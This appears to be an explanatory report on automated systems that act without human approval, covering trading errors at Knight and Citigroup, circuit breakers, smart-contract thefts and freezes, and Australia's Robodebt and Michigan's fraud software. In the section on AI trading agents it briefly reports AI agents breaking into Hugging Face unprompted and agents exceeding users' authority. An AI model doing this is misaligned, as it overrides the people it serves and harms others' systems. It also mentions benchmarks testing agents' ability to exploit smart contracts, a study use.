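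In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and it never retested the function. The flag now turned on the new feature on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it turned on Power Peg, which sent child orders (the smaller orders used to fill a customer's order) without stopping.

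On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. In about 45 minutes they produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

The loss comes to about $170,000 a second. This is an average, since the total depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

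Knight had warning of the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, relied entirely on people watching it. The screen showed the firm's positions but not its limits, so viewers had to remember the limits to notice a breach. PMON sounded no alarm, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight added an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders almost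 immediately.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses even if no one yet understood the fault.

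A person could have helped more earlier, when the code was installed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode. Comparing the eight servers might have taken a few minutes, whereas nobody could have reviewed the 4 million executions. Under the approval rule, it was well worth having a person approve the code change, but impractical to have one approve the orders it produced.

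### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with market access, whether they trade their own money, act for customers or let customers direct their own trading through the broker's connection. Such a broker must have controls and procedures reasonably designed to:

- prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold;
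- prevent erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates;
- ensure compliance with the other regulations that apply.

The broker must also keep a written description of these controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply.

These rules don't require a person to approve each order. The financial limits have to prevent bad orders from entering the market, but PMON could only display positions after the trades had happened. People are responsible for designing, reviewing and certifying the limits.

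That kind of sign-off can fail too. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not noticing that the rule required him to certify something else. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies that breached profit-and-loss limits.

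### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the total before clicking "Execute", but a price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the price of a unit. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Accepting that figure may have been automation bias, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

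A pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, reports that 65 of these were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could override all the soft warnings without reading them. The most important warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled to it would have learned only that the software lacked the market data to calculate the basket's value.

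Several other checks, some automatic and some human, came before and after the pop-up:

| Check | Automatic or human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total shown before execution | Human | The trader accepted a wrong figure |
| Soft warnings in the pop-up | Human | The trader dismissed them |
| Hard limits in the order system | Automatic | Stopped $255 billion |
| Suspension rules in the trading algorithm | Automatic | Held back $163 billion |
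| Desk monitoring the algorithm | Human | A covering employee did not escalate 284 alerts |
| Separate risk team | Automatic filter, then human | E-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |
| Trader's own risk screen | Human | The trader saw an unexpected position and cancelled the order |

The $255 billion figure comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), which reports that $189 billion reached the algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts that amount at $196 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, which came about 14 minutes after the algorithm started, and several European indices briefly fell sharply. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

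The automatic checks stopped most of the order, and they would have stopped all of it if Citigroup had set a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had such a limit for about nine years. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in a basket, which alone would have allowed a 349-stock basket worth up to $698 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket with the same number of stocks to reach $87 billion. Systems that limit the size of each trade or payment therefore also need a limit on the total.

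People can also loosen a limit and forget about it. One rule in the algorithm suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident.

Hard limits can also cause harm when they work as intended. In an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, a client wanted to move a holding between banks, which required the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same price. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. The exchange executed this purchase with no matching sale, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Neither the limit nor the monitoring system had shown staff that the two original orders belonged together.

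The trader who made the 2022 error finally caught it while checking a colleague's work on a different screen. That screen displayed the firm's actual positions, and the trader saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. This evidence was independent of the order screen, which had repeated the original mistake.

### Do market-wide halts calm a falling market?

A trading halt is also a machine-generated decision that takes effect without approval. Software receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second. When the index has fallen 7%, the software sends a message to the exchanges, which then stop trading in every stock. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, affecting more than 9,000 securities each time.

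The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures by hand on those days. Its staff waited on a conference call for word of the halt and stopped trading about a minute after each trigger. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps, according to the MWCB Working Group. That is a small number for this market, but a minute can matter a lot because the E-mini's worst fall in 2010 took 15 seconds. The automatic halts were imperfect too, since options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades.

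Automatic halts are easy to defend when a mistaken one stops trading for only 15 minutes and a late one could do far more harm. A halt that lasts all day is harder to defend, because investors with good reasons to sell cannot do so until the next morning. Studies disagree about whether the halts calm markets.

The working group concluded that the March 2020 halts had worked as intended. Volatility subsided after trading reopened, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But halts are designed to begin at extreme moments, so some calming would be likely without them. The group compared the four days that had halts with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring, but it could not observe the same four days without halts. Its members also ran the exchanges whose rules it was judging.

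The same problem affects the World Federation of Exchanges' *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), a study by an industry group. It compared trading before and after the four halts and found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. It also found that the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock halts.

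Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change after an event with the change in a comparison group over the same period. This method is better suited to separating a halt's effect from calming that would have happened anyway. They found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after trading reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped overall, despite making trading conditions worse at first.

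A more serious criticism is that the prospect of a halt can speed up the fall that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that they won't be able to sell during a halt, however bad the news gets. As the market nears the threshold, these investors want to hold fewer shares, so prices must drop further to attract buyers, which brings the threshold closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

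The researchers tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold, with volatility rising faster the closer the market got. The data fit the model, but a market that has already dropped 6% is probably volatile with or without a halt rule.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the 2020 halts. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two European venues and found that trading slowed as each interruption approached. The working group noted that the S&P 500 kept falling after each halt in 2020 but began rising before it reached the 13% threshold.

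These findings don't refute the model. Clapham studied short interruptions, which restrict investors far less than a market-wide halt does. Three of the four halts in 2020 came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was little trading to observe beforehand. Four events are also too few to show that a threshold doesn't pull prices toward it.

China is the clearest example of halts going wrong. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide halt at a fall of 5%, with a second threshold that closed the market for the day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) note in an earlier version of their paper that the market once hit the second threshold only seven minutes after reopening from the first halt. The rule was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abandoned it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*,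 a later study of those two days, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

A 5% threshold was tight for a market as volatile as China's. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, recommends wider thresholds where prices normally move more. He would also look for direct signs that a market has stopped functioning, instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020, and he thinks the market would probably have kept functioning without the halts.

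The Flash Crash looks different by that test because buy orders had almost disappeared, and a five-second pause gave buyers time to return. A 15-minute pause during a pandemic adds much less to what investors know. This evidence suggests that the case for automatic pauses is stronger when trading itself has broken down than when prices are falling because of real news.

### AI agents in trading

The programs at Knight and in the Flash Crash followed narrow instructions, such as selling at 9% of recent trading volume. An AI agent can choose which securities to buy and how to buy them, so its mistakes are harder to anticipate.

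FINRA (2025) included a new section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, which guides US brokerage firms on compliance. The report names AI agents as an emerging risk, citing agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed the user's intended authority, and multi-step tasks that are difficult to audit afterwards. FINRA did not write separate rules for agents. Its rules are technology-neutral, so a firm's existing duty to supervise its business under Rule 3110 also covers generative AI, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* explains. The report's advice on monitoring includes logs of prompts and outputs, records of which model version a firm used, and human review with regular checks for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Such checks are closer to auditing than to approving each decision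 in advance.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further and suggests practices that include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether, keeping detailed activity logs, and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down (as described in Almazora (2026), *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). An agent with no access to the trading system can only advise, which is the most cautious of the five regimes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

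Some retail brokers are moving towards automatic execution. After Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of trading by agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that the lawmakers, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, raised concerns about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

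Accountability is especially hard to establish when an offence depends on intent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to by a person. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks what could replace proof of intent if agents committed a financial crime without a person directing them. A hard limit works without proof of intent because it blocks an oversized order whatever the reason for it.

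An agent's orders would still pass through the broker's limits under Rule 15c3-5, because the rule applies to the broker's market access whoever or whatever generated the order. Those limits protect brokers and markets from orders that are too large, mispriced or repeated, but they protect a customer much less from a bad investment. Suppose a saver asks an agent to manage $40,000, and it puts the whole sum into one small company's shares. The saver can afford the order, and it is normal in size, close to the market price and not a duplicate, so it could pass every financial check that Knight lacked. To stop it, the saver or the broker would need to set a limit for that account, such as no more than 5% of the money in any one company.

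## What do smart-contract losses show about code that nobody can stop?

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Most blockchains have no one in charge of cancelling transactions. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which digital assets. Many computers keep copies and follow the same rules for adding transactions, so no single operator can reverse a payment.

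A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them under conditions written into its code. A lending contract, for example, might hold a borrower's collateral and sell it automatically if its price falls too far. The lender doesn't have to trust the borrower or a bank, because the code will make the sale whatever either of them wants. But if a bug lets a stranger withdraw the collateral, the network will process that withdrawal like any other, and it will be just as hard to stop.

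Designers can add waiting periods, votes, emergency powers or extra signatures. Four large losses show how these measures work and fail in practice.

### The DAO, June 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors who wanted to leave could split off their share into a "child" fund. The contract paid them before it reduced their balance, as Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) explains. On 17 June 2016, someone used this flaw to collect the same money many times. Hacking Distributed (2016) put the loss at about $53 million, and Fortune puts it at roughly $60 million.

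The stolen ether (Ethereum's currency) had only reached a child fund, though, and the rules blocked withdrawals from new child funds for about 27 days. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) told users the same day that there would be plenty of time to discuss what to do. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining funds, originally worth around $100 million, out of the attacker's reach.

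The community also needed the time because its first remedy was faulty. Developers released software that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO. Eleven days after the theft, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) warned that attackers could exploit the new rule to make the network's computers do unpaid work, which could keep out legitimate transactions.

The final remedy was a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' funds into a contract where investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that the change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and that about 85% of miners (the operators who added transactions to the ledger) adopted it. The ether was still in those funds because the 27 days only set the earliest date the attacker could start withdrawing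 it.

Some users rejected the fork and kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016), they argued that Ethereum had promised programs that would run exactly as written, and that people with different laws and customs could not agree on whose transactions deserved reversal. They would accept changes that fixed the blockchain itself, but not changes to rescue the users of one program.

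They also objected to how the community had decided. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, announced a vote on 15 July. Holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part, with 87% of that ether in favour, according to PrivacyTools' *Ethereum Classic*. Critics pointed out that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO, Fortune (2016) reported. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on the Foundation's behalf that there was no right decision, but that time limits required a quick choice. A month was long enough to save the money, but the losing side had good reason to call the resulting vote unrepresentative.

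In his message on the day of the theft, Buterin also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in one contract until they had more experience with bugs. The DAO held about 15 times that. Such a cap limits how much money an error can lose even if nobody responds in time, though it doesn't make the error less likely.

### Compound, September 2021

Compound is a lending service built from smart contracts. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to the code. Each change took seven days, with two for review, three for voting and two for a timelock, according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug*. A timelock is a fixed wait between approving a change and executing it, so that users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first.

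Proposal 62, which changed how Compound distributed COMP to reward its users, passed by 729,781 votes to none. It took effect on 29 September 2021 with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. By that evening they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had any controls to stop the payments and that a repair would take seven days. Compound could pause some other functions, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2020).

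Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that made the payments. His estimate was too low because, as Tally, a newsletter on this kind of governance, explained, more tokens kept flowing in from a reserve. According to the final figures from Compound (2021), users returned 163,000 COMP and kept about 200,000. They had therefore wrongly claimed about 363,000, more than half of it after the bug was public. The unreturned tokens were worth about $60 million.

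Within hours of the discovery, one member proposed switching off the rewards. Most votes favoured this, but he cancelled the proposal on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' services that claimed COMP automatically. A repair that avoided this problem took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

The delay that held back the repair had also failed at its main purpose, which was to catch faulty changes before they took effect. Proposal 62 went through the same review and timelock as any other change, and several community members vetted it, but none of them noticed the bug.

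Tally asked whether timelocks were worth their risks and described two alternatives. One is to give a small group emergency powers to bypass the usual process, as Compound's competitor Aave did. The other is to create a fast track for urgent proposals, with a shorter delay and a higher voting threshold.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency called Bean, already had a fast track like that. A proposal could take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting weight supported it, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. Voting weight came from deposits, and a new deposit counted immediately.

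On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, along with a second proposal to donate $250,000 to Ukraine relief, which drew people's attention. A day later the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral because it must be repaid within the same transaction. The loan gave the attacker 79% of the votes, enough to approve the first proposal. The attacker then collected the assets and repaid the lender, keeping $76 million of the $181 million taken, according to Halborn's *Explained*.

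The thief got the theft approved through a vote that was valid under Beanstalk's rules. Token voting is meant to be safe because voters lose money if they choose badly, but this voter held a stake for only one transaction. According to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*, the project's leaders admitted that their vote count had no protection against flash loans. An outside firm had audited the code before Beanstalk introduced the flaw.

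Beanstalk's emergency route put the 24-hour wait at the wrong point, before the vote. Members had that day to look at a proposal with little support, and then the vote and the theft happened together. At Compound, the last two days of waiting came after the vote, so users could see that a change had passed before it took effect. Beanstalk's team shut off voting and paused the contracts after the theft, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2022). If there had been even a few hours between the vote and the payout, the team might have done so in time to prevent the theft.

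### Bybit, February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required human approval to move much of its ether, which it kept in a multi-signature wallet. Three of six designated people had to sign before the wallet released any assets, so a thief couldn't empty it with one stolen key or the help of one corrupt employee.

On 21 February 2025, three people signed a Bybit transaction that differed from the one on their screens. Attackers had tampered with the web page of Safe{Wallet}, an outside product that Bybit used for signing, and the real transaction gave them control of the wallet. They moved all $1.46 billion out within 13 blocks, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so this took roughly two and a half minutes. That is a loss of about $560 million a minute, 55 times the average rate at Knight Capital.

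The security firm Sygnia found no breach of Bybit's own systems, Calcalist reported. The three signers had probably all relied on the same display. If each had an independent 60% chance of noticing a false transaction, all three would miss it about one time in 16. But when they all have only the same convincing fake to judge by, their chances are not independent, and the second and third signatures add almost nothing.

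*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends that signers check each transaction on a separate, secure computer. They would compare its hash, a code that changes if any detail of the transaction changes, with the one shown on the device that holds their key. Similar independent evidence finally alerted the trader at Citigroup. But comparing hashes is tedious, and signers who have seen many match will be tempted to skim the next one.

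Bybit's wallet also allowed a single transaction to replace the code that controlled it. That transaction needed only the same three signatures as a payment, though it could give someone else control of the wallet. A safer design would let the signers release payments promptly but put a timelock on any change of control.

### What each defence costs, and who controls it

These defences give different people different powers, and each has a cost even when nobody attacks.

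| Defence | Who controls it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timelock | Software enforces the wait, but someone has to use it to check or respond | Slows repairs as well as attacks |
| Emergency pause | A few key-holders, a council or a vote | Blocks honest users, and its holders can misuse it |
| Withdrawal cap | Whoever can change the cap | Honest users cannot take out large sums quickly |
| Multiple signatures | A named group of signers | Slower payments, and little protection if all the signers see the same false information |
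| Freezing an address | The issuer of a currency, key-holders or the network's operators | They can freeze an innocent person's money, perhaps under pressure from a government |

If Bybit's wallet had released no more than 1% of its initial balance a day, the thieves would have taken about $15 million on the first day, and staff would have had until the next day to respond. But if customers had lost confidence and demanded half of their money, the exchange would have needed 50 days to pay them from that wallet. The cap would also have needed protection from the signers, because otherwise attackers who gained control of the wallet could have removed it.

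*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) is the largest comparison of emergency powers. It covers 705 losses from 2016 to 2026 and examines 52 interventions in detail. Groups of key-holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. These times are counted from the first credible alert, so the total exposure can be much longer. The $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went unnoticed for six days.

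Speed didn't guarantee a good result. By the researchers' measure, key-holders' interventions were 38% successful on average and councils' were 54%, but there were only nine council cases, and councils may have faced easier incidents. The five cases the researchers classed as votes averaged 88%, but they were a mixed group, and in two of them other people had frozen the money before the vote.

A theft from the trading service Balancer in November 2025 gives a clearer comparison. Balancer's designers had made each pool of assets pausable, but only for a fixed time, so that users could eventually rely on nobody being able to interfere. That time had run out for an older set of pools, and nobody could stop the attack on them. The team could still pause a newer set, and did so after a monitoring service raised the alarm. Elem and Talmon recommend letting the power to pause expire only after the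 code has passed specific security tests.

Freezing a single address does less harm to other users than pausing a whole service, and in the sample studied, narrower interventions contained incidents about as well as broader ones. But an intervention can be too narrow. When the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze suspected attackers' addresses after the Balancer theft, 78.5% of the money still escaped because the freeze didn't cover another way of authorising transfers.

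Users of a contract with a pause button have to trust whoever controls the button not to press it for the wrong reason or let a thief get the key. Elem and Talmon treat this as a constant drawback for users, even if nobody ever presses the button. Some projects give up such powers for this reason. After the same theft, an emergency group at the service StakeWise recovered $20.7 million by cancelling tokens in the attacker's wallet and reissuing them. The team then started a vote to renounce that ability. Blockchains themselves can also have such powers. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with minor changes.

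### Freezing the money stolen from Cetus

On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker had moved about $61 million to Ethereum by the time Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, began refusing those from the attacker's addresses, which trapped the other $162 million. They did this by updating a configuration file, without a vote, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*.

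Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash* reported that Justin Bons, the founder of an investment firm, accused Sui's validators of colluding to censor transactions and pointed out that there were only 114 of them. If so few validators could agree to block a thief, they could agree to block someone else, and a regulator could order them to. The Sui Foundation denied that it could block addresses or control validators. Its critics replied that it didn't need formal control, because validators had strong financial reasons to follow its suggestions.

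Defenders of the freeze saw little merit in letting a thief leave with money that the network could hold. In the Tavus article *Decentralised networks are not anarchy networks*, the head of a legal technology company argues that validators are responsible for the integrity of their network. The freeze also had to be quick, because the attacker had already moved more than a quarter of the money and a vote like the one that followed took two days.

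Freezing the money could not return it, because only the attacker could sign transactions to move it. Validators therefore voted on an upgrade that would let a specified address act for the attacker's accounts in exactly two transactions. Validators representing 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) set out the rules in advance and excluded the Foundation's own stake from the count. But the Foundation also organised the vote, lent Cetus money and held two of the six keys to the wallet that received the funds.

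It made sense to freeze the money quickly and hold a vote before moving it, because validators could lift a mistaken freeze by editing the file again, while a mistaken seizure would be much harder to reverse. But there was no agreed rule beforehand on who could freeze an account, on what evidence or for how long. Aryan Sheikhalian, head of research at a venture capital firm, told Jakobson in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that he thought the decision was a legitimate use of social consensus, but he warned against making a habit of "freeze first, govern later". One remedy would be a freeze that lapses automatically after a few days unless a vote extends it.

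In 2016, The DAO's waiting period held the stolen ether, so nobody had to freeze it. Cetus had no waiting period, so people with power over the whole network had to impose one.

### Faster attacks and the length of a useful delay

AI agents can now look for flaws in smart contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes EVMBench, an earlier test that asked agents to find, repair or exploit 120 known flaws. Across 14 combinations of agent and model, finding the flaw was the main bottleneck, more than repairing or exploiting it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 541 real incidents on nine blockchains. An agent passes the repair task only if its fix stops the original attack and still lets legitimate transactions through.

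The EVMBench result is for models from early 2026, and newer models are stronger. But both tests use flaws that were already documented, so a model may have learned about some of them in training. An agent's score therefore doesn't show how often it would find an undocumented flaw.

If agents were held back by difficulty finding vulnerabilities, then getting better at it helps thieves as well as auditors. Auditors' main advantage is that they can search before the contract holds any money. A timelock on new code gives them time to do so, and an agent that checks each proposal could use that time better than Compound's reviewers did.

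A delay is long enough if defenders can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before it ends. By Elem and Talmon's medians, a one-day delay gives a council ample time but is usually too short for a vote. Compound's two-day timelock gave users time to withdraw their money before a bad change took effect, but not to block the change with a new proposal, which took seven days.

A person could not have saved Beanstalk by pausing it, because the vote and the theft took a single transaction. A hard limit has to stop such an attack before it executes. One recent system, the Phylax Credible Layer, lets a contract's developers write rules specifying outcomes that should never occur. The software that orders transactions on the network simulates each one first and drops any that would break a rule. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon describe it as free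 of false positives by construction, which means only that it enforces the rules as written. A careless rule could still block honest users, and an attack that nobody anticipated could pass.

Faster attackers can't shorten a withdrawal delay that the contract enforces, so a delay that used to give defenders enough time still can, unless many attacks at once overwhelm them. Delays on repairs are more dangerous, because a public proposal to fix a flaw also reveals the flaw to attackers. If an agent can turn that proposal into an attack within hours, a seven-day vote leaves the contract exposed for most of a week. It would be safer to let a small group immediately pause the affected function until a fixed date, and to vote on the repair while the money can't move.

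## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits?

Automated errors at benefits agencies have lasted for years, whereas someone usually notices the missing money within minutes or days when trading software or a smart contract fails. The agencies' errors harmed people who had no part in running the software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software calculated debts and left benefit recipients to disprove them. Michigan's software issued many fraud findings by itself, while staff took part in others. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed families whom a risk model had selected.

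### How Robodebt turned uneven earnings into debts

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had figures for yearly pay. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging, and compared the result with the income the recipient had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), if the average for a fortnight was higher, the department asked the recipient to prove that the reported income was right. If the recipient didn't, it demanded repayment.

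Suppose a shop worker has no job for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. She then works for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims no benefits. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

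| | Her actual record | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the department asks for A$5,850 and may add a 10% penalty. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Australia had amended its social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. People who took such work were the most likely to have uneven earnings.

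Before Robodebt, officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They examined the file, contacted the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from employers, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. This was slow work, and officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt let the department raise a debt from the tax figure without confirming it with anyone. Recipients had to find evidence against the debt themselves, sometimes for work done as far back as 2010.

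The scheme worked like delayed execution, since a debt took effect unless someone objected in time. But only the person accused of owing the money could object, and she needed old payslips to do so.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly 100,000 a year. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

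### Five years of warnings

The first legal warning came before the scheme started. The Law Society Journal reports that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The following March, a cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal.

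By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice along with a false claim that the department had since changed its plans for averaging. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The anti-corruption commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

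Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, which suggests that the rulings had so little effect partly because those officials didn't hear about them. It also recommended a public collection of the tribunal's first-level decisions on social security. Without one, a recipient would have struggled to discover that others had already won with the same argument.

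The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful. It later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In 2021, the first settlement of a class action added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. After A$35 million for the company that financed the lawsuit, the remainder averages about A$3,500 per person. The newspaper puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme had collected.

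A wrong debt notice can do harm that far exceeds the debt and that no refund can undo. The court noted many documented deaths connected to Robodebts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and automated accusations of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) could take a case from first suspicion to collection without anyone at the agency looking at it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the process:

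1. The software compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If she didn't answer in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
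5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it began seizing her tax refunds. The agency could then take part of her wages.

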